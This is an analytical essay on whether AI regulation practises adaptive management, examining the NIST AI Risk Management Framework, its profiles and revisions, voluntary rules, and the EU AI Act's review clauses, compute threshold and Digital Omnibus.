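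A hospital might want software to sort patients by urgency. To *map* the risks, staff would describe what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could fail. To *measure* them, they would test how often it underrates a serious case, and whether it does so more often for some groups of patients. To *manage* them, they would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, monitor the software in use and be ready to switch it off. The *govern* function applies throughout and covers policies, training and responsibilities. The framework divides the four functions into 72 specific outcomes, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

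A hospital that does all this is practising something like passive adaptive management on its own software, since it has an objective, monitors results and can change course. But nothing in this process helps NIST find out whether its framework works, because the hospital doesn't have to tell NIST that it uses the framework or how many serious cases the software missed.

### A living document

NIST calls the framework "a living document" and says it will review its content and usefulness regularly. In the 2023 text, the first part of the version number changes with major revisions and the second with minor ones, and a table records every change. NIST also expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

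That is a better procedure for revision than the white paper had, since users can see what changed and when, but it has no criteria for what evidence would justify a change. In a short section on the framework's effectiveness, NIST encourages users to check whether the framework has helped them and leaves its own evaluations to future work. NIST does not seem to have published such an evaluation since.

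NIST has mostly expanded the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector and leave the core text unchanged. The generative AI profile of July 2024 lists 12 risks, including invented facts and assistance with weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. KPMG describes a draft cybersecurity profile that NIST wants organisations to use alongside the framework.

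Profiles let NIST respond to new technology without revising the whole framework, and the generative AI profile came only 18 months after the framework. But each profile extends the original advice to a new area on the assumption that the advice works.

Outcome data would help, and NIST has begun to discuss how to collect it. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report in November, still lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work.

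### Revision by instruction

The first revision of the core text began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration presented this as a defence of free speech and wanted federal policy to stop steering AI towards what it called "social engineering agendas". Opponents objected that false information and discrimination remain risks of AI whatever a federal agency calls them, and that an agency valued for technical neutrality should not edit its guidance to suit the party in power.

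The administration has a reasonable point about misinformation. Somebody has to decide what counts as false, and a company that follows federal guidance on this may remove lawful speech. More generally, the objective in adaptive management depends on values, so an elected government may change it without new data. If the US government decided that duck numbers mattered more than the harvest, biologists would need a new objective but could keep their models of duck populations.

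Some of the references, however, rest on claims of fact. The govern function includes giving priority to diversity and inclusion in managing AI risk, partly on the expectation that people with different backgrounds will notice different problems. Someone could test that by giving mixed and uniform teams the same faulty system and counting the faults each team finds. If mixed teams found no more, NIST would have good reason to drop the advice. NIST included the advice without running this test, and the Action Plan ordered the references deleted without any such evidence.

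This revision therefore involves no learning in Holling's sense, because nobody compared a prediction with a result. It could also make later learning harder. If a developer stops measuring how often its model spreads false medical claims because the guidance no longer mentions them, anyone who wants to reconsider the revision will have no data. In the duck programme, by contrast, the annual survey would continue even if the objective changed.

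The revision has also been slow. In August 2026, NIST's website still described a new version as in progress, and NIST does not appear to have published one by early December, more than 16 months after the order. The revision may involve more than deleting words, but NIST has not made a draft public.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Agencies must use the new term in websites, reports and policy documents, but they need not rewrite old ones, and the legal definition stays the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). The next day NIST retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework", but a revised version would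 be a new federal document, so it will probably use the new term.

### Can voluntary rules show what to legislate?

Neither text cites adaptive management, and the resemblance seems to come from elsewhere. The UK government presented its approach as consistent with earlier British reviews of digital regulation and innovation, and its "agile and iterative" language belongs to the software tradition that Reuel and Undheim also drew on. NIST built on international standards for risk management. Both frameworks state broad objectives and promise monitoring and revision, but neither sets out rival hypotheses or proposes actions that would distinguish between them.

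The argument for starting with voluntary rules is that officials can learn with little effort and avoid writing a mistake into law. Industry in Britain supported this approach for its flexibility, and officials in Washington currently prefer it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

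The five British principles have not changed since March 2023, and NIST's core text is still version 1.0, which suggests that voluntary rules are no easier to revise than binding ones. Officials reconsider the limits on duck hunting every year even though those limits are binding, and a voluntary framework could adopt a similar routine.

Voluntary rules also produce misleading evidence, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies follow the NIST framework, and in one year 6 of them (2%) have a serious AI failure, compared with 42 of the other 700 (6%). If the framework explains the difference, getting every company to follow it would cut failures from 48 to about 20. If the 300 were already more careful, there would still be 48. The figures fit both explanations, but an agency could test which is right by offering help with the framework to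 a randomly chosen half of the companies that ask for it, then comparing the two halves a year later.

Even this comparison requires somebody to know about the failures, and companies have little reason to disclose them. Governments can be just as unwilling to share information. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders cannot learn from these tests without seeing the rules.

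Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal effect. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. When NIST edits the profile, it therefore changes what a company can rely on in a Texas court, without a vote in Texas. This gives NIST a strong reason to explain the evidence behind each edit.

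A government that wants to learn before it legislates could leave companies' conduct voluntary but make reporting compulsory. The white paper floated a version of this for large language models, a legal duty to report models above a certain size, but called specific regulatory action premature. In October 2026 ministers moved some way towards this approach with a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith is rightly wary of how wide the power is, but inspectors with legal powers could obtain evidence which three and a half years of voluntary principles have not produced.

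## How the EU AI Act provides for its own revision

The EU AI Act is binding law, and legislators planned its revision in far more detail than the British and American governments planned theirs. The Act bans a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people into significant harm. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change some of these provisions itself. Other changes require a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

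### Who can change what

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | Every year |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and Council, by a new law | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Every year |
| Compute threshold and benchmarks for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | None of its own |

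The eight areas include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. Under *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of these areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of hiring software, but adding a dangerous use outside the eight areas would require legislation.

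Under *Article 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission holds these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends, and either institution can revoke them at any time. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and an objection from either blocks the measure. Reuel and Undheim left open which steps their shorter route to binding rules would skip. The EU's version skips parliamentary amendment and negotiation but still lets Parliament or the Council veto the result.

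Article 112 of the Act sets out the European Commission's review duties. Every year the Commission must assess whether the high-risk uses or the prohibitions need changing, and report to Parliament and the Council. It must also report on the eight high-risk areas, the transparency rules and the system of supervision by August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by August 2029. The annual assessment does not cover the compute threshold, although technical progress makes that number outdated faster than almost anything else in the Act. The first scheduled report broad enough to include it is due in 2029.

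### The first annual review

The European Commission sent its first annual assessment, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The report drew on the views of member states, a public consultation with 547 responses, and 3,791 entries in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

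Most member states saw no need for changes and thought it was too early to tell. In the consultation, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. Those shares may understate the demand for change, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the existing list.

The incidents were the nearest thing to data on outcomes. Commission staff sorted them by the part of the Act that might apply. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, deserved a closer look, and two thirds of those raised questions about the prohibitions. The database takes most of its entries from news stories around the world, often with too little detail to classify them, so the Commission avoided giving precise proportions for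 much of its analysis. The data also stopped at 31 May 2025, so the newest incident was nearly a year old when the report came out.

This exercise found that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, because these systems do not manipulate the victim into doing anything. The Commission also listed several other uses to monitor, including AI companions, therapy chatbots, debt collection and political deepfakes, but did not propose adding any of them to Annex III.

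These reviews can come too early to assess whether the Act works, as the Commission's reasoning on emotion recognition shows. Several respondents wanted to ban software said to read people's emotions in migration procedures, where the Act treats it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules gave too little protection. But those rules had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody could have collected such evidence. A review at that stage can still identify harms that the Act doesn't mention.

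### The compute threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold, whose level is disputed. Lawmakers settled on the current figure of 10^25 operations in 2023. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany later pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk.

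In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and had given lower priority to other items, including the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act by early December.

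Part of the difficulty is that the case for raising the number and the case for lowering it are both good. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability. After three years they need 1/216 of it:

10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 operations.

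To keep covering every model as capable as the original ones, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to that level. If the threshold stayed the same, a company could train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the limit. With the methods of three years earlier, an equally capable model would have needed about 10^27 operations, or 100 times the limit. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. At the average rate, efficiency would more than double during a six-month objection period, before a new threshold could take effect.

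Lowering the compute threshold, however, would bring in many ordinary models, and raising it would exclude capable ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If the Commission spared smaller developers by raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover those models.

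The Commission could still catch these models, because it can designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. The February priorities therefore seem to be in the wrong order. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had already warned that efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) were undermining compute thresholds. Better capability criteria would address all three, whereas a new compute threshold would be out of date again within a year or so.

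The technical argument reflects a disagreement about what the threshold is for. It should fall as methods improve if the danger is an absolute ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, but rise with the frontier if the danger comes from models that are ahead of everyone's defences. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, which on their own would justify a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which lets more developers reach the threshold and is usually a reason to raise it. Thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art", but the Commission has to work out what that means.

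Officials also struggle to observe the training compute that the threshold measures. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They objected that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, when its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

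### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's only substantial revision so far, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), came through ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for general-purpose tools that have adequate safeguards. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

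The main argument for the delay is that the standards were late. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications, is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, which covers only quality management, did not appear until October 2026. National authorities were late too. If the duties had applied on time, the maker of an exam-grading system would have had to prove that its product was accurate and its data suitable without an agreed way to do so. On this view, legislators saw that the preparations had failed and adapted the timetable.

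One objection is that the postponement was a retreat, and that none of the evidence for it came from practice. The late standards show that companies and regulators were not ready, but not whether the duties would reduce discrimination or how much compliance would cost, because no company had yet been subject to them. The postponement also delayed any chance to start learning this from practice.

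Some of the loss of protection will be permanent. The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If a hiring tool is launched in November 2027, an employer could buy it years later and its maker would still owe none of the high-risk duties, as long as the design had not changed significantly. The delay extended this exemption to products launched during another 16 months.

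The delay seems defensible given the missing standards, but it was a missed opportunity to learn. Officials could have spent those 16 months measuring how often hiring or exam-grading systems make serious errors, to have a baseline for comparison once the duties apply. Legislators do not ask for such a baseline in the recitals, where they explain their reasons. Other changes in the Omnibus will make comparison harder. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for companies' plans for monitoring their high-risk systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead.

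The delay may also apply to the Commission's power of revision. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same starting date for it, December 2027. Read literally, this would stop the Commission from adding a high-risk use before then. But Article 97 grants the power from August 2024, so lawyers could argue either way.

One change did follow some experience with the rule it amended. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support staff in developing their understanding, because businesses had reported that the original duty was burdensome and unsuitable for some of them. Those reports are relevant evidence about the burden on businesses, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cited no evidence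 on whether staff had learned anything.

The two new prohibitions come closer to adaptive management. The Commission had looked at incidents and identified a gap, and legislators closed it, citing the duty to keep the list of prohibitions under review. But Parliament voted less than four weeks after the Commission sent its report, so the review probably supported a decision that was already being made.

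### Certainty and democratic control

EU law allows the Commission to amend only the "non-essential" elements of legislation by delegated act. This restriction is meant to keep political choices, such as what to ban and which parts of life need special protection from AI, under democratic control. Members of Parliament can amend a bill in public, but they can only accept or block a delegated act. Automatic renewal weakens their control further, since the Commission keeps its powers if nobody acts.

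The usual reply is that elected politicians remain in charge because they can object to any measure or take the power back. That is reasonable for the compute threshold, which few members of Parliament are equipped to recalculate. It is less convincing for removing a high-risk use from Annex III, because people who lose protection may not hear about it within three months. Technical measurements should probably have a fast procedure, while decisions to withdraw a safeguard should probably get more scrutiny.

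The companies' worry about planning, which Reuel and Undheim conceded, also applies to the threshold, and Bertuzzi saw it as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. But keeping the old number has not given developers much certainty, because they have known since at least July 2025 that a revision was under discussion, but not when it would come or how large it would be. A published formula for updating the threshold would let it change while giving developers something to plan around.

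In the final Omnibus, legislators chose certainty over adaptation. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties for Annex III start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Schrepel recommends this kind of trigger. Parliament and the Council replaced it with fixed dates, which give companies a firm deadline. However, the duties can no longer begin early if the standards arrive sooner, and they will still begin in December 2027 if the standards are missing.

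The Omnibus also undermines the main argument for delegated powers, which is speed. Legislators passed it in about eight months, under an imminent deadline. The Commission had longer, and a procedure meant to be quicker, but did not produce a new compute threshold. Wider delegated powers would not have helped, because the Commission already had the power it needed, but a deadline might have. In the Omnibus, legislators set one for another delegated act, on overlaps with product safety law, which the Commission must adopt by 2 August 2027.

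### The Act as adaptive management

Of the five elements of adaptive management, the Act is strongest on the power and duty to revise. Its broad objectives are clear, but they include both protecting people and encouraging the use of AI, and the review articles give no guidance on how to trade one off against the other. Monitoring has started. Uuk reported that in autumn 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. But the annual review still depends heavily on press coverage.

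The Act sets out no rival hypotheses, and the closest it comes to informative action is the regulatory sandbox. Each member state should have at least one sandbox in operation by August 2027, and the European Commission expects them to help identify gaps in the rules. Neither Article 112 nor the first annual report mentions adaptive management. Schrepel found review clauses in many of the EU's digital laws, so the Act's clauses probably owe more to ordinary EU drafting than to Holling and Walters.

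The compute threshold would be a good place to add the missing test, because the competing views already predict different results. If training compute is still a good guide to danger, models just above the threshold should score much higher on tests of dangerous capabilities than models just below it. If efficiency gains have made compute a poor guide, the two groups should score about the same. The Commission's evaluators could write down both predictions and test, say, 20 models from each side on their ability to carry out a cyberattack. If 14 models above the threshold succeeded and only 3 below it, the Commission would have grounds to keep the threshold. If the figures were 14 and 12, moving the threshold would do little good, and the Commission should classify models by their capabilities instead.
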